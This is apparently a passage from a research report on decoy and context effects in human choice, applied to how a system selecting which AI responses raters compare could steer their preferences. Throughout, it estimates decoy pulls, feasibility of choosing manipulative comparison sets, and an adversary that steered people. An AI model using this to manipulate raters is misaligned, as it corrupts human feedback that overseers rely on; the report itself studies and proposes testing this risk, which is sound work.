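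Liu and Trueblood found reversed decoy effects even though they described every option with two numbers. In their first experiment, 199 online workers, whose pay depended partly on accuracy, chose among jobs that involved counting circles or squares, such as four screens of 12 objects, three of 16 or two of 24. Decoys meant to produce attraction and compromise effects both shifted choices in the opposite direction to the one intended. The researchers call this reversal quite robust, and context effects persisted even when workers completed the jobs they chose and could learn what they liked. Experienced raters may therefore still be sensitive to the other responses in a set, but a system choosing the set could not assume that a decoy would shift their choices as intended.

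Most of this research concerns decoys that are worse than the target, but the compromise effect may be similarly fragile. Hasan and colleagues cite two studies in which attraction and compromise effects often occurred together. They also cite an experiment by Chang and Liu in which the layout changed the size of the compromise effect.

### A large preregistered test

Hasan and colleagues tried to resolve the conflicting results on presentation. A journal accepted their plan before they collected the data, so they could not choose their tests after seeing the results. Of their 2,293 participants, 1,996 each made 12 choices from sets of three. The options were highlighters, paper towels, walking shoes, apartments, laptops and cars, each described by two qualities. They varied the order of the options, the grouping of the information and whether people saw numbers or bar graphs, which gave 24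 conditions.

The attraction effect was robust across the conditions. Its strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs, but not on the grouping, so Cataldo and Cohen's result does not seem to be a general rule. When people chose either the target or the competitor among walking shoes, they chose the target 61.7% of the time, compared with 64.4% in an earlier experiment with nearly the same figures.

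This is strong evidence that the effect is real, and it shows that the effect can occur without numerals. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016) likewise reports good evidence for the effect in two of three experiments with scatterplots, and an inconclusive result in the third. But a bar or a point on a graph still gives an exact value for a single quality. Judging the thoroughness of a whole answer is more like looking at a photo of a hotel room, where Frederick and colleagues found no effect.

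The main measure in the registered report uses only sets of three, so it doesn't show whether the decoys violated regularity. Castillo notes that researchers call two findings the "attraction effect", only one of which violates regularity. Castillo measured both in one experiment. In the kettle example, a decoy that hardly anyone picks can put the target ahead only by violating regularity.

### Worse than the target, but not clearly worse than the competitor

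Rath and colleagues offer another explanation for the film result. Researchers usually check a decoy against the target and the competitor one quality at a time. Rath and colleagues argue that they should instead ask people to choose between whole options in pairs. Ideally, the target would beat the decoy almost every time, while the competitor would beat it only about half the time:

$$P(\text{target beats decoy}) \gg 0.5 \qquad P(\text{competitor beats decoy}) \approx 0.5$$

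The films did not meet this condition, because people had rated the decoy well below the other two. The same objection seems to apply to the half-strength grape drink, which most people would presumably also rank below normal cherry.

In the kettle example, the expected effect depends on how raters judge the responses. The target and the competitor each total 13 points for brevity and thoroughness, and the decoy totals 11. A rater who forms one overall impression would find the decoy worse than both by the same amount. A rater who considers each quality separately would find it worse than the target on both qualities but worse than the competitor on only one. Rath and colleagues would expect an attraction effect only from the second rater.

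To test their explanation, they used rectangles and new star-like shapes. Students had to pick the rectangle with the largest area, or the star that would need the least sand to fill it out into a square. The target and competitor were equally good by these measures, and the decoy was worse than both. When 61 students compared the shapes in pairs, they recognized the decoy as worse more often beside the target than beside the competitor, by 18 percentage points for stars and 8.5 for rectangles.

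Rath and colleagues then placed three shapes in a triangle, the arrangement in which Spektor and colleagues had found reversals. With stars, 42 students chose the target over the competitor 53.7% of the time, a small but statistically clear attraction effect. With rectangles, 68 students chose it 50.0% of the time, which is neither attraction nor repulsion. Rath and colleagues also reanalysed Spektor and colleagues' 2022 data from a task with bars and found no reliable effect in either direction.

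A final experiment examined why the decoy effect might appear when rectangles are in a row but not when they are in a triangle. Forty-two students compared pairs of rectangles and rated the difficulty on a seven-point scale. They rated the decoy easier to compare with the target than with the competitor, by 0.7 points when the rectangles were side by side and 0.4 when they were diagonal. A row may therefore make it easier to notice that the target beats the decoy. The accuracy results gave less support, since students were right 87% of the time when comparing the decoy with the target and 85% with the competitor, a difference too small to be meaningful.

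This explanation fits many of the conflicting results, but the evidence for it is still limited. The experiments differed in more than the decoy's position relative to the competitor, because stars are less familiar than rectangles and harder to judge. The researchers did not preregister the star experiment with three shapes, and they applied their explanation to the films only afterwards. A better test would keep the same target and competitor and change only how clearly the competitor beats the decoy. The researchers also accept that other studies have documented reversals well. Their condition alone cannot explain these reversals, because it predicts no effect when it is not met. To explain them, the researchers suggest that the display can lead people to pay more attention to some comparisons than to others.

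If Rath and colleagues are right, an ordinary reward model would be a poor tool for finding decoys. When the target and competitor have equal scores, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the decoy will lose to both equally often, so it cannot represent the difference that makes a decoy effective. A set chooser would need more detailed information, such as separate predictions for brevity and thoroughness or records of how often the decoy lost to each response.

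### When to expect an effect

These conditions come from experiments with products, gambles and shapes. None of them guarantees the result, as the reversals with numbered job descriptions show. The evidence for the last condition comes mostly from the Kool-Aid result.

| Condition | Likely effect of the decoy |
|---|---|
| Numbers or simple graphs describe two qualities, and people are nearly indifferent between the target and the competitor | Helps the target |
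| People easily see that the target beats the decoy but find the decoy hard to compare with the competitor | Helps the target |
| People must taste, see or otherwise experience a quality | Usually none |
| People already have a clear preference between the target and the competitor | Little or none |
| The decoy looks equally bad beside the target and the competitor | Probably none |
| The competitor stands between the target and the decoy in a row of shapes | Hurts the target |
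| The decoy is unpleasant enough to spoil the appeal of similar options | May hurt the target |

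## Do people judging written answers show them?

Without numbers to compare, a rater has to read the answers, work out how they differ and decide which differences matter. In the closest experiment on written material, a decoy appeared to strongly affect how people ranked documents, though the design doesn't rule out other explanations. Studies of search clicks and online medical information offer weaker evidence of decoy effects. None of this research used AI-written responses.

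### When is one answer worse than another?

Anyone can see that a quality rating of 50 is better than one of 40. A flaw in a text is less obvious, and raters must notice it and agree that it is a flaw.

Suppose the target in the kettle example tells the user to boil equal parts of vinegar and water, wait an hour, and rinse the kettle well. The competitor gives the same method and adds a citric acid alternative, advice on stubborn limescale, and a note on how often to repeat the treatment. The simplest way to make a decoy is to delete the rinsing step from the target. But this makes the answer shorter, so a rater who likes brevity may prefer it to the target. To be worse than the target on both qualities, the decoy must replace the missing step with something longer and useless, such as two sentences on how common limescale is.

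It is harder to design a decoy that is worse because of a factual error. The decoy might copy the target but tell the user to wait five minutes instead of an hour. A rater who knows little about limescale could miss the difference, or notice it without knowing which answer is correct. The competitor also recommends an hour, which would help the rater decide but also makes the competitor look more accurate than the decoy. The decoy's only advantage over the competitor is then that it is shorter.

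If the error were dangerous, such as advice to scrub the kettle while it is plugged in, brevity would hardly matter. Raters would reject the decoy as quickly beside the competitor as beside the target, so Rath and colleagues would expect no attraction effect. A change of tone has a different problem. Some raters would find a chattier version of the target worse, but others would find it friendlier and vote for it.

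Raters who miss the flaw see two equivalent answers and split their votes between them. In the earlier made-up figures, the target won 45% of choices against the competitor alone. Suppose a fraction $q$ of raters notice the decoy's flaw. None of them picks the decoy, and seeing it raises the target's share among them by $g$ percentage points. The other raters divide the target's 45% equally between the target and the decoy. The overall shares, in percent, are then

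$$\text{target} = q(45 + g) + 22.5(1 - q) \qquad \text{competitor} = 55 - qg$$

The target beats the competitor when

$$g > \frac{32.5 - 22.5q}{2q}$$

| Raters who notice the flaw | Gain the target needs among them |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5.0 points |
| 90% | 6.8 points |
| 80% | 9.1 points |
| 70% | 12.0 points |
| 50% | 21.3 points |

The average gain in Huber and colleagues' experiment was 9.2 points, which would be just enough if 80% of raters noticed the flaw. A system choosing the responses therefore needs a flaw that most raters notice but do not find so serious that they dismiss the answer outright.

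People may avoid a decoy without noticing that it is worse than the target. *Status Quo Bias and the Decoy Effect* (2020) describes an experiment that found no decoy effect among lotteries with three possible outcomes each. The researchers suspect that the extra outcomes made it harder to see that one lottery was worse than another. Only about 1.5% of people chose the decoy, so vote-splitting does not explain the result. People may have rejected the decoy because the competitor offered a bigger top prize, without closely comparing the decoy with the target. A rater could likewise dismiss a poor answer without thinking any better of the one it resembles.

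### Ranking documents

The closest test with human raters comes from research on web search. In *Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Eickhoff (2018) asked online workers to rank three documents by their relevance to a topic. Each group contained a relevant document (the competitor), a document that was not relevant (the target), and a third that was either a decoy, similar to the target but a poorer match for the topic, or an irrelevant document unlike the other two. Eickhoff built 150 of these groups from web pages, news reports and medical articles, and showed the documents in random order.

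Workers ranked the target first 35% of the time when the decoy was present and 12% when the unrelated document replaced it. The relevant document still came first most often in both cases, but an increase of 23 percentage points is large, particularly for a wrong answer. The conditions that Huber and colleagues set out in defence of their finding would suggest little effect when one option is clearly better. Vote-splitting would also have lowered the target's share, since the decoy was the document most like it.

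Eickhoff did not show workers the target and competitor without a third document, so his result does not establish whether adding the decoy raised the target's share. He also reported no significance test for this comparison. He chose the decoys with a keyword-matching formula, and workers may not have agreed that the decoys were worse than the targets.

The workers may also have learned something from the decoy. Someone who doesn't understand a medical topic could reasonably take two similar documents out of three as a hint about what the topic means. That inference would help the target even without an attraction effect. Raters of AI responses might reason the same way when two answers agree and a third does not, especially on questions they cannot check. A system that chooses the responses could exploit this by adding a second answer that only has to agree with the target.

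### Clicking on search results

Decoys also occur by accident. In *Decoy Effect In Search Interaction*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) looked for them in records of 103 people using Chinese search engines in three laboratory studies. They counted a result as a decoy if it was similar to another result, appeared within five places of it, and was rated substantially less relevant by outside assessors. The top ten results of the searches contained 2,317 such pairs. The researchers then compared clicks on the better document in each pair with clicks on similar documents that had no decoy.

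The last column of this table shows the difference in the odds of a click after adjusting for the document's rank, the search task and the user:

| Dataset | Clicked, decoy nearby | Clicked, no decoy | Adjusted odds of a click with a decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| THUIR2016 | 13.9% | 13.9% | 44% higher |
| THU-KDD | 22.7% | 20.7% | 24% higher |
| THUIR2018 | 30.6% | 17.5% | 141% higher |

Only the third dataset showed a significant difference before the adjustment, but all three did afterwards. Users also rated documents with a decoy as more useful. However, the researchers scored unclicked documents as zero for usefulness, so more clicks would raise the average even if users found the documents they opened no more useful.

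A bigger problem is that the documents with decoys may have been better. A document counted as having a decoy only if it was substantially more relevant than a neighbour. The comparison documents did not have to meet this condition and could be up to two relevance grades lower than the documents they were matched with. The researchers did not adjust for relevance, so users may have clicked the documents with decoys more often because those documents answered their questions.

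Clicks also differ from the choices used to train a reward model because a user can open several results, so an extra click on the target does not mean that a competitor lost one. The study is better evidence that decoy-like pairs are common in ordinary text collections than that they change people's preferences. A system selecting from a large pool of AI responses might find such pairs without writing them.

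In the third dataset, users who knew less about a topic tended to give higher usefulness scores to documents with a decoy. Users were also more likely to click these documents when the task was easier. Chen and colleagues interpret this as evidence that knowledge and task difficulty change the decoy's influence, although differences in relevance could again explain the results.

### Judging articles and people

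Decoys may also affect ratings of credibility. *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation* (2024) reports a decoy effect in the judgements of both people and language models, but the effect appeared across fewer conditions and topics in people. A system that chooses which responses raters compare would find it harder to exploit an effect that depends on the topic.

Research on hiring also suggests that decoys can work without numbers. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, cite a 1999 experiment by Slaughter and colleagues that found the attraction effect when people judged job candidates from videos, without numerical ratings. This conflicts with the work of Frederick and colleagues, who found no effect whenever people had to perceive a quality for themselves. Judging a candidate from a video is similar to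 judging a written answer, because people have to assess strengths from a performance that mixes many qualities.

Evidence also suggests that raters of AI responses often lack firm opinions, which on Simonson's account should make them more open to context effects. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often form preferences on the spot from cues in the task. In two datasets of the kind used for RLHF, they found that annotators' inconsistencies were systematic and did not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators in *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) did not notice when researchers swapped their choices. Neither study shows that the other responses in a set caused the instability.

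### Picking, ranking and scoring

Developers collect preferences in all three ways. The studies of documents do not show which format is most vulnerable, because they also differed in their materials, participants and decoys.

The task format changes what happens when a rater misses the decoy's flaw. If the rater must pick one response, a vote for the decoy takes a vote from the target. If the rater ranks all three, the target can finish second and still be recorded as beating the competitor when the developer splits the ranking into pairs. A set chooser could therefore use a subtler decoy in a ranking task, because the target would lose less from vote-splitting.

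Ranking may also strengthen the effect of a noticeable flaw in the decoy. A rater who ranks every response has to place the decoy, which may draw attention to the target's superiority over it. Someone picking a single winner can discard the decoy early and compare only the other two. This is a plausible explanation for the large effect in Eickhoff's ranking task, but testing it would require raters to judge the same documents in both formats.

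When raters give scores, the effect of a decoy depends on whether they see the responses together. A poor answer shown beside two good ones might raise both of their scores without changing their order. It would help the target only if it raised the target's score more than the competitor's. If raters see one response at a time, the system can't manipulate which responses appear together, although raters' memory of earlier responses could still influence them.

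Separate judgements may also be more accurate. Eickhoff found that workers agreed with expert labels 79% of the time when they judged documents one by one. Agreement was 71% when they ranked documents in a task designed to produce a decoy effect and he treated only the top document as relevant. The difference reflects both the decoys and the change in format, so it can't be attributed to the decoys alone. He also cites several studies in which people compared documents more reliably than they judged them separately. Replacing comparisons with individual scores could therefore remove one source of error and add another.

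### When the rater is a language model

Several language models have shown context effects when acting as judges, but the main experiments used products, job candidates and category labels instead of AI responses.

In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) asked models from the GPT-3, T5 and Mistral families to choose among products described by price and quality. They measured how much more often a model chose the target, the product a decoy is meant to favour, when the decoy was present. Only five of the 14 scores in their main results were positive. For Flan-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, a decoy for the cheaper product raised that product's share by 20 points, but a decoy for the more expensive product lowered that product's share by 18 points. Adding any third product may have made the model favour the cheaper one. The researchers conclude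 that instruction training introduces or strengthens human-like biases, but the decoy results support this only for some combinations of model and product.

Valkanova and Yordanov found a more consistent effect in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now several generations old. Each model acted as a recruiter and chose between candidates for six jobs. A typical target had three years' experience in one skill and six in another, the competitor had the reverse, and the decoy had two and five. Because the models strongly favored candidates in certain places in the list, the researchers presented the candidates in every order. Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to choose the target for all six jobs, and GPT-4 for five of the six. Warning the models about decoys did not remove the effect.

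The researchers compared each set of three with a plain pair, so the increases count as violations of regularity. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that an applicant could exploit this by submitting a second, inferior CV under another name. A model that writes several responses for another model to judge could try something similar, but its judge would read full answers instead of two numbers.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested jev-1.13.0, a commercial model that assigns a probability to each option in a list. The task was to identify the subject of customer requests and news stories. Adding an option similar to the strongest wrong answer took probability from that answer and increased the odds in favour of the right one by about 10%. An attraction effect would have lowered those odds.

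A reworded copy of the wrong answer also drew most of its probability from the original. The right answer's average probability fell only from 65.6% to 64.0%, whereas the logit model predicts a fall to about 49%. This resembles the earlier example of "cat" and "feline". The experiment is better evidence about near-copies than about decoys, because the similar options were other subject labels rather than plainly worse versions of an existing one.

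Rajput and colleagues also asked the model a separate yes-or-no question about each option. This almost eliminated the influence of the other options, but the model chose the right answer 8.7 percentage points less often. Judging responses separately may similarly reduce accuracy when a language model acts as the rater.

### An experiment that would settle the question

No published study appears to have planted a decoy among AI responses and measured how human raters' choices changed. Such an experiment would be fairly simple. Researchers could start with several hundred prompts, each with two different responses that raters choose about equally often. They could then randomly assign new raters to see the pair alone or with one of these additions:

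| Added response | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| A worse version of the first response | Whether a decoy helps the response it resembles |
| A worse version of the second response | Whether reversing the decoy reverses the shift |
| A reworded copy of the first response | How much vote-splitting hurts |
| A poor response unlike either | Whether any third response has the same effect |
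| A much shorter or longer response | Whether raters favour the middle option |

A separate group of raters would first compare each proposed decoy with the target and with the competitor, to confirm that it is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the competitor. Without this check, a null result could mean either that decoys do not work on text or that the researchers wrote unsuitable ones.

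The order of the responses would need to be random. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the impact of cognitive biases in question answering systems*, found that people choosing the best of several written answers strongly favoured those near the top of the list, and more so as the number of answers grew. If the target usually came first, adding any third response could strengthen this preference and look like a decoy effect.

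Some raters would also need to pick a winner, while others ranked the responses and others scored them. In the picking task, the main result would be the change in the target's share of all choices from its share in the plain pair. An increase would violate regularity. If the share fell and raters often chose the decoy, that would suggest they had missed its flaw. If the unrelated poor response raised the target's share just as much as the decoy did, the decoy's similarity to the target would not explain the increase.

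The number of choices required depends on the size of the effect. For a target that wins about half of the plain pairs, a standard calculation gives the number needed in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of $d$:

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{d^2}$$

Detecting a 10-point change requires about 390 choices per condition, a 5-point change about 1,570 and a 2-point change about 9,800. These figures assume independent choices, so the experiment would need more choices if raters judged several prompts or many raters judged the same one. Community Alignment contains over 233,000 comparisons, which suggests that even the largest of these experiments would be feasible for a company that already collects preference data.

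A second stage could replace the handwritten decoys with ones that a program selects from independently sampled responses. Comparing results from the two stages would show whether a system that chooses which responses raters see needs to write decoys or can find effective ones among a model's ordinary outputs.

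## How far could a chosen comparison set push a target response?

If raters chose according to the logit model, a set chooser could not change which of two responses they favoured. In the kettle example, if the target has a score of 0 and the competitor has a score of 0.2, the target gets 82 votes for every 100 the competitor gets, whatever else is in the set. Estimating how far a set chooser could push the target therefore requires a model in which the other responses affect this ratio.

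### Adding pulls to the logit model

Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, proposed the context-dependent model (CDM), which makes a small change to the logit model. Each response keeps its own score, but every other response in the set can raise or lower it. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Choice Set Optimization Under Discrete Choice Models of Group Decisions*, call this influence a pull. In their version of the formula, the adjusted scores and choice probabilities are

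$$r(y \mid S) = r(y) + \sum_{z \in S,\, z \neq y} p(z, y) \qquad P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y \mid S)}}{\sum_{x \in S} e^{r(x \mid S)}}$$

where $p(z, y)$ is the pull of response $z$ on response $y$. A positive pull makes $y$ more attractive and a negative one makes it less so. If every pull is zero, the CDM becomes the logit model.

We now add the decoy to the kettle comparison. The decoy has a score of -2.2 and a pull of 0.45 on the target, and we assume all other pulls are zero.

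| Response | Own score | Pull from the decoy | Exponential of the total | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0 | 0.45 | 1.57 | 54% |
| Competitor | 0.2 | 0 | 1.22 | 42% |
| Decoy | -2.2 | none | 0.11 | 4% |

The target had 45% in the plain pair, so it gains nine points and overtakes the competitor. These numbers are invented, but the gain is close to the 9.2-point average in Huber and colleagues' original experiment.

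The CDM leaves out any influence that depends on a combination of responses, such as a decoy that works only when a second decoy is present. Seshadri and colleagues consider this a decent approximation for small sets, and it greatly reduces the number of parameters to estimate. With a pool of 10 responses, the CDM has 89 free parameters, compared with 9 for the logit model and 4,097 for a model that allows any pattern of choices.

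The approximation becomes doubtful as sets grow. Because pulls add up, a second decoy just like the first would raise the target's share to 63%. In a ranking task with nine responses, seven such decoys would raise it to 92%. No experiment suggests that raters would respond this way to seven poor answers, and they might well become suspicious of the answer that all seven resemble.

### How strong a pull the target needs

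The CDM sets no limit on how far a set chooser could push a target response. Seshadri and colleagues give an example in which an option wins 80% of the choices in a set of three, yet loses to each of the other two by 89% to 11% in pairwise choices. The limit in practice depends on how strongly context affects real people's choices.

In the kettle example, the outcome changes with the strength of the decoy's pull on the target as follows:

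| Pull | Target | Competitor | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| -0.20 | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| 0 | 43% | 52% | 5% |
| 0.10 | 45% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.20 | 48% | 48% | 4% |
| 0.34 | 51% | 45% | 4% |
| 0.45 | 54% | 42% | 4% |

A pull above 0.09 violates regularity, but the target needs a pull above 0.2 to win. An experiment could therefore detect an attraction effect too weak to change the result of this comparison.

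The value of 0.34 comes from an experiment in *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions* (2014), in which 16 people chose among gambles. When a decoy was present, they chose the target 57.3% of the time, the competitor 40.8%, and the decoy about 1%. That difference between target and competitor corresponds to a pull of about 0.34 if the two were equally popular without the decoy, as the researchers assumed.

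A decoy of a given strength matters most in close contests. A pull of 0.45 multiplies the target's odds against the competitor by 1.57, so the target wins only if it had at least 39% of the votes in the plain pair. A target that starts with 20% ends with 28% of the votes cast for the two main responses. To make raters prefer a clearly worse answer, a system would need a much stronger effect than the average in Huber and colleagues' experiment.

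However, training data consists of many comparisons, and some are close. Suppose the target is a style of answer, such as brevity, and brief answers are slightly behind in half the comparisons and far behind in the rest. A system that chooses the comparison sets could give brief answers the majority in the close half and win them some more votes in the other half.

### Finding the best responses to add

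Tomlinson and Benson framed the set chooser's task as an optimization problem they call PROMOTION. A group of people choose from an original set, and someone may add options from a pool. The problem is to find the additions that make a given option the favourite of as many people as possible.

An option counts as a person's favourite if that person is more likely to choose it than any other option in the original set. The target can therefore succeed even if an added option gets more votes. This definition suits a ranking task, where the target only has to rank above the competitor.

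Under IIA, PROMOTION is trivial because adding options never changes anyone's favourite. Tomlinson and Benson proved that it is NP-hard under three models with context effects: the CDM, elimination by aspects and the nested logit model, in which people first choose a category and then an option within it. A fast method for solving every case of an NP-hard problem would also quickly solve a large family of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly.

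Their proof for the CDM needs only one person and three original options. Suppose that the target scores 1, rival A scores 10 and rival B scores -10. Each addition carries a whole number. It raises the target's score by that number and rival B's score by twice as much, and nobody ever picks the addition itself. If the pool contains additions numbered 3, 5, 7 and 8, some of the possible results are:

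| Additions | Target | Rival A | Rival B | Favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | -10 | Rival A |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 6 | Rival A |
| 3 and 7 | 11 | 10 | 10 | Target |
| 5 and 7 | 13 | 10 | 14 | Rival B |

The target wins only when the additions sum to exactly 10, because a smaller sum leaves it behind rival A and a larger one fails to beat rival B. Finding numbers in a list that sum to an exact total is NP-hard, so PROMOTION is at least as hard.

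The proofs for the other two models rely on a conflict between two people. In the nested logit version, Ann initially favours the target and puts the additions in the same category as it, while Ben initially favours the competitor and puts them in the same category as that. Each addition takes votes from the target in Ann's case and from the competitor in Ben's. The set chooser must add enough to change Ben's favourite without changing Ann's. In the elimination-by-aspects version, the additions share features that Ann values in the target and features that Ben values in the competitor.

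PROMOTION becomes easy when these conflicts disappear:

| Model | Condition that makes the problem easy |
|---|---|
| CDM | The original set has two options, and either there is only one person or the pulls are the same for everyone |
| Nested logit | Everyone sorts the options into the same categories |
| Elimination by aspects | No addition shares features with both the target and one of its rivals |

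In each of these cases, the set chooser can consider the additions one at a time and include each one that helps. The kettle comparison meets the CDM condition if the set chooser treats all raters as one typical rater. The chooser can then include any response that raises the target's score by more than the competitor's.

### Why hardness offers little protection

Finding the best manipulation can be much easier when raters see small sets. If a rater compares four responses and two must be the target and competitor, the set chooser has only two places to fill. Tomlinson and Benson call their NP-hardness results encouraging because they make the best possible manipulation difficult to find, but those results describe how the work grows in the worst case as the pool grows, when the set chooser may add any number of options.

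ActiveUltraFeedback generated 30 responses per prompt. A pool of that size leaves 28 candidates for those two places, or 378 possible pairs, which a computer could check almost instantly. Even a pool of 1,000 responses would give fewer than 500,000 pairs. A nine-response ranking task drawn from a pool of 30 has about 1.2 million possible sets, which is still manageable.

A system choosing the comparison set also doesn't need to find the best one. Tomlinson and Benson designed an approximate method and tested it on records of customers choosing policies from Allstate, an American insurer. They grouped the policies into 24 types and used about 97,000 choices to fit separate CDMs to homeowners and other customers. For every pair of types, they tried to make the less popular one the favourite by adding some of the other 22.

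Some set of additions achieved this for 252 of the 276 pairs (91%). A simple method that repeatedly added whichever option helped most failed in 37% of those 252 cases. The approximate method solved every case at its more careful settings and failed in 2 to 26 cases at its faster ones. Checking every possibility meant testing about four million sets for each pair.

The simple method may have failed because an addition can help without changing anyone's favourite. In the kettle example, two weak decoys with pulls of 0.15 each would put the target ahead together, but neither would do so alone. A method based only on which option is ahead would therefore have no reason to add either decoy.

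The 91% success rate probably exaggerates what a set chooser could do with real people. Tomlinson and Benson never showed the chosen sets to customers, so the result applies only to the fitted models. The solutions could also contain up to 22 additions, far more than a rater would see. And customers may have looked at policies because of what they already wanted. Someone looking for cheap cover might view several cheap policies and then buy one, and the fitted CDM could then wrongly show cheap policies making each other more attractive.

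### What the set chooser would have to know

The harder problem for a system choosing the comparison set is estimating the scores and pulls used in the calculation. To find a comparison close enough for an added response to change the result, it must estimate how raters trade one quality for another. It must also estimate whether each possible addition would help or hurt the target, and by how much.

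Dumbalska, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A map of decoy influence in human multialternative choice*, measured how a third option's effect depends on its position relative to the other two. Online participants first guessed the monthly rents of 250 houses from photographs, seeing each house twice. They then ranked sets of three houses with stated rents from best deal to worst, with stars to remind them of their earlier guesses. Two houses in each set were equally good value according to the participant's own guesses, but one was cheaper and the other was better. The third came from a grid of 10 quality levels and 10 price levels.

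Even after this careful preparation, the two houses were not closely matched. The 189 participants in the analysis chose the better house over the cheaper one about 70% of the time. The researchers suspect that guessing rents had made people focus on quality. In the CDM, a pull of 0.45 would raise the cheaper house's share from 30% to only about 40%. A system that had learned a rater's tastes from one kind of task could similarly misjudge the rater's preferences in another.

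As expected, the effect depended on the third house's position. A third house that was worse than one of the main two moved choices towards that house, as did one that made that house the middle option. A third house that was better than one of the main two moved choices towards the other. Each kind shifted preferences by about 3 to 5 percentage points.

These shifts are smaller than they may appear because Dumbalska and colleagues compared decoys for one house with decoys for the other and did not test a plain pair. A four-point difference around a share of 30% corresponds to a total pull of about 0.2. If each decoy contributes half, a set chooser gets a pull of 0.1, which would leave the kettle target five points behind its competitor.

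The researchers explain the whole pattern with a model in which people judge each quality relative to the average in the set. The value of option $y$ on quality $i$ is

$$u_i(y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(y_i - \bar{y}_i - c_i)/s}}$$

where $y_i$ is the option's score, $\bar{y}_i$ is the average score in the set, $c_i$ shifts the curve and $s$ sets how steep it is. The curve is steepest near the average, so a small change there makes a large difference. The option's overall value is a weighted average across the qualities. With equal weights, $c_i = 0$ and $s = 1$, the kettle responses have these values:

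| Third response | Brevity | Thoroughness | Target's value | Competitor's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | none | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Decoy | 7 | 4 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Worse decoy | 6 | 3 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| Extreme option | 10 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Better version of the target | 9 | 6 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The decoy lowers the average for thoroughness. This helps the target more than the competitor, because the target's thoroughness is close to the average and the competitor's is far above it. A better version of the target has the opposite effect, because it raises the average for brevity and makes the target's main strength look ordinary.

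A set chooser could therefore help the competitor by misjudging which of two brief answers raters prefer. If raters prefer the supposed decoy to the target, it will take votes from the target and push the remaining votes towards the competitor. This mistake is easier to make with text than with houses described by rent and star rating. Other researchers have also found reversals with different layouts, which add a further risk.

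The worse decoy in the table has a larger effect than the original one. Dumbalska and colleagues' results also seemed to show stronger effects from more distant decoys. *Multialternative Decision by Sampling* (2018) suggests that a decoy very similar to the target works less well because people are less likely to notice the target's advantage over it. But a set chooser can't just pick the worst response available, because on Rath and colleagues' account, a decoy that raters also find clearly worse than the competitor should have no effect.

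The model reproduced the human results closely, but two alternative formulas fitted them equally well. A single underlying pattern explained about 95% of the variation in the effects of the third house. People who showed a stronger attraction effect also tended to show a stronger compromise effect. A system choosing comparison sets could therefore learn much of what it needed about a rater from a few kinds of comparison.

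Individuals still differed. Only 22% of participants showed the attraction, compromise and similarity effects all in the expected direction. In the study of 16 people choosing gambles, the decoy's effect on the target ranged from a loss of 7 points to a gain of 22. A system that chose decoys based on their average effect would sometimes make a particular rater less likely to pick the target.

### Estimating the pulls from data

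Measuring each decoy's pull separately would be impractical. Estimating one decoy's pull to within 0.2 would require roughly 770 choices with the decoy and another 770 without it, but raters usually see a given set of responses only once or a few times, and each new prompt has new responses.

A system would instead have to predict pulls from what the responses have in common. Seshadri and colleagues describe a version of the CDM that makes this more realistic by giving each option two short lists of numbers. The first describes how the option affects others, and the second describes how others affect it. The pull of option A on option B is calculated by multiplying each entry in A's first list by the matching entry in B's second list and adding the results. A language model could perhaps learn to produce these lists from the text of a response, and so predict pulls between responses that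 no rater had seen.

The records would also need to contain sets of different sizes. Seshadri and colleagues proved that choices from sets of a single size cannot determine the pulls. If an option wins 80% of the choices in a set of three, the data fit equally well whether people like it for its own sake or choose it because of the other two. Community Alignment, in which every annotator chose from four responses, would have this problem. A system that controlled the size of the set could avoid it by also showing raters some of the same responses in pairs.

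Context effects estimated from one task may not apply to another. Seshadri and colleagues fitted the CDM to a task in which people saw three nature photographs and picked the one least like the others. Similar photographs lowered each other's chances of being picked, as expected when people look for the odd one out. If raters were told to reward originality, a response that resembled the target might likewise lower the target's chances.

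A system that picks the decoy with the highest estimated pull from hundreds of candidates will tend to pick one whose pull was overestimated by chance. The chosen decoy would then usually help the target less than predicted, and sometimes it would not help at all.

### Steering people with a learned model

One set of experiments shows that a program can learn to influence people from records of their ordinary choices. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network to predict people's decisions in a simple game. They then trained a second program, the adversary, to steer the network towards decisions they had chosen in advance, and finally used the adversary on people. Training the adversary directly on people would have taken an enormous number of trials.

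In one game, participants repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and a smiling or sad face showed whether they had earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game, so it could not assign more to the target square.

The network had learned from 484 people, and the researchers tested the adversary on another 157. These participants chose the target square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal rewards. In simulations against the network, the adversary assigned the target square's rewards when the player was likely to choose that square and see them. It assigned the other square's rewards when the player was unlikely to choose it, so most of them went unseen.

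The adversary did better against the network, which chose the target square 76.4% of the time. About three-quarters of the predicted shift from 50% therefore carried over to people. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that differences between the people who supplied the training data and the people tested may explain some of the gap. Since the adversary had trained against the network, it may also have exploited network errors that people would not make.

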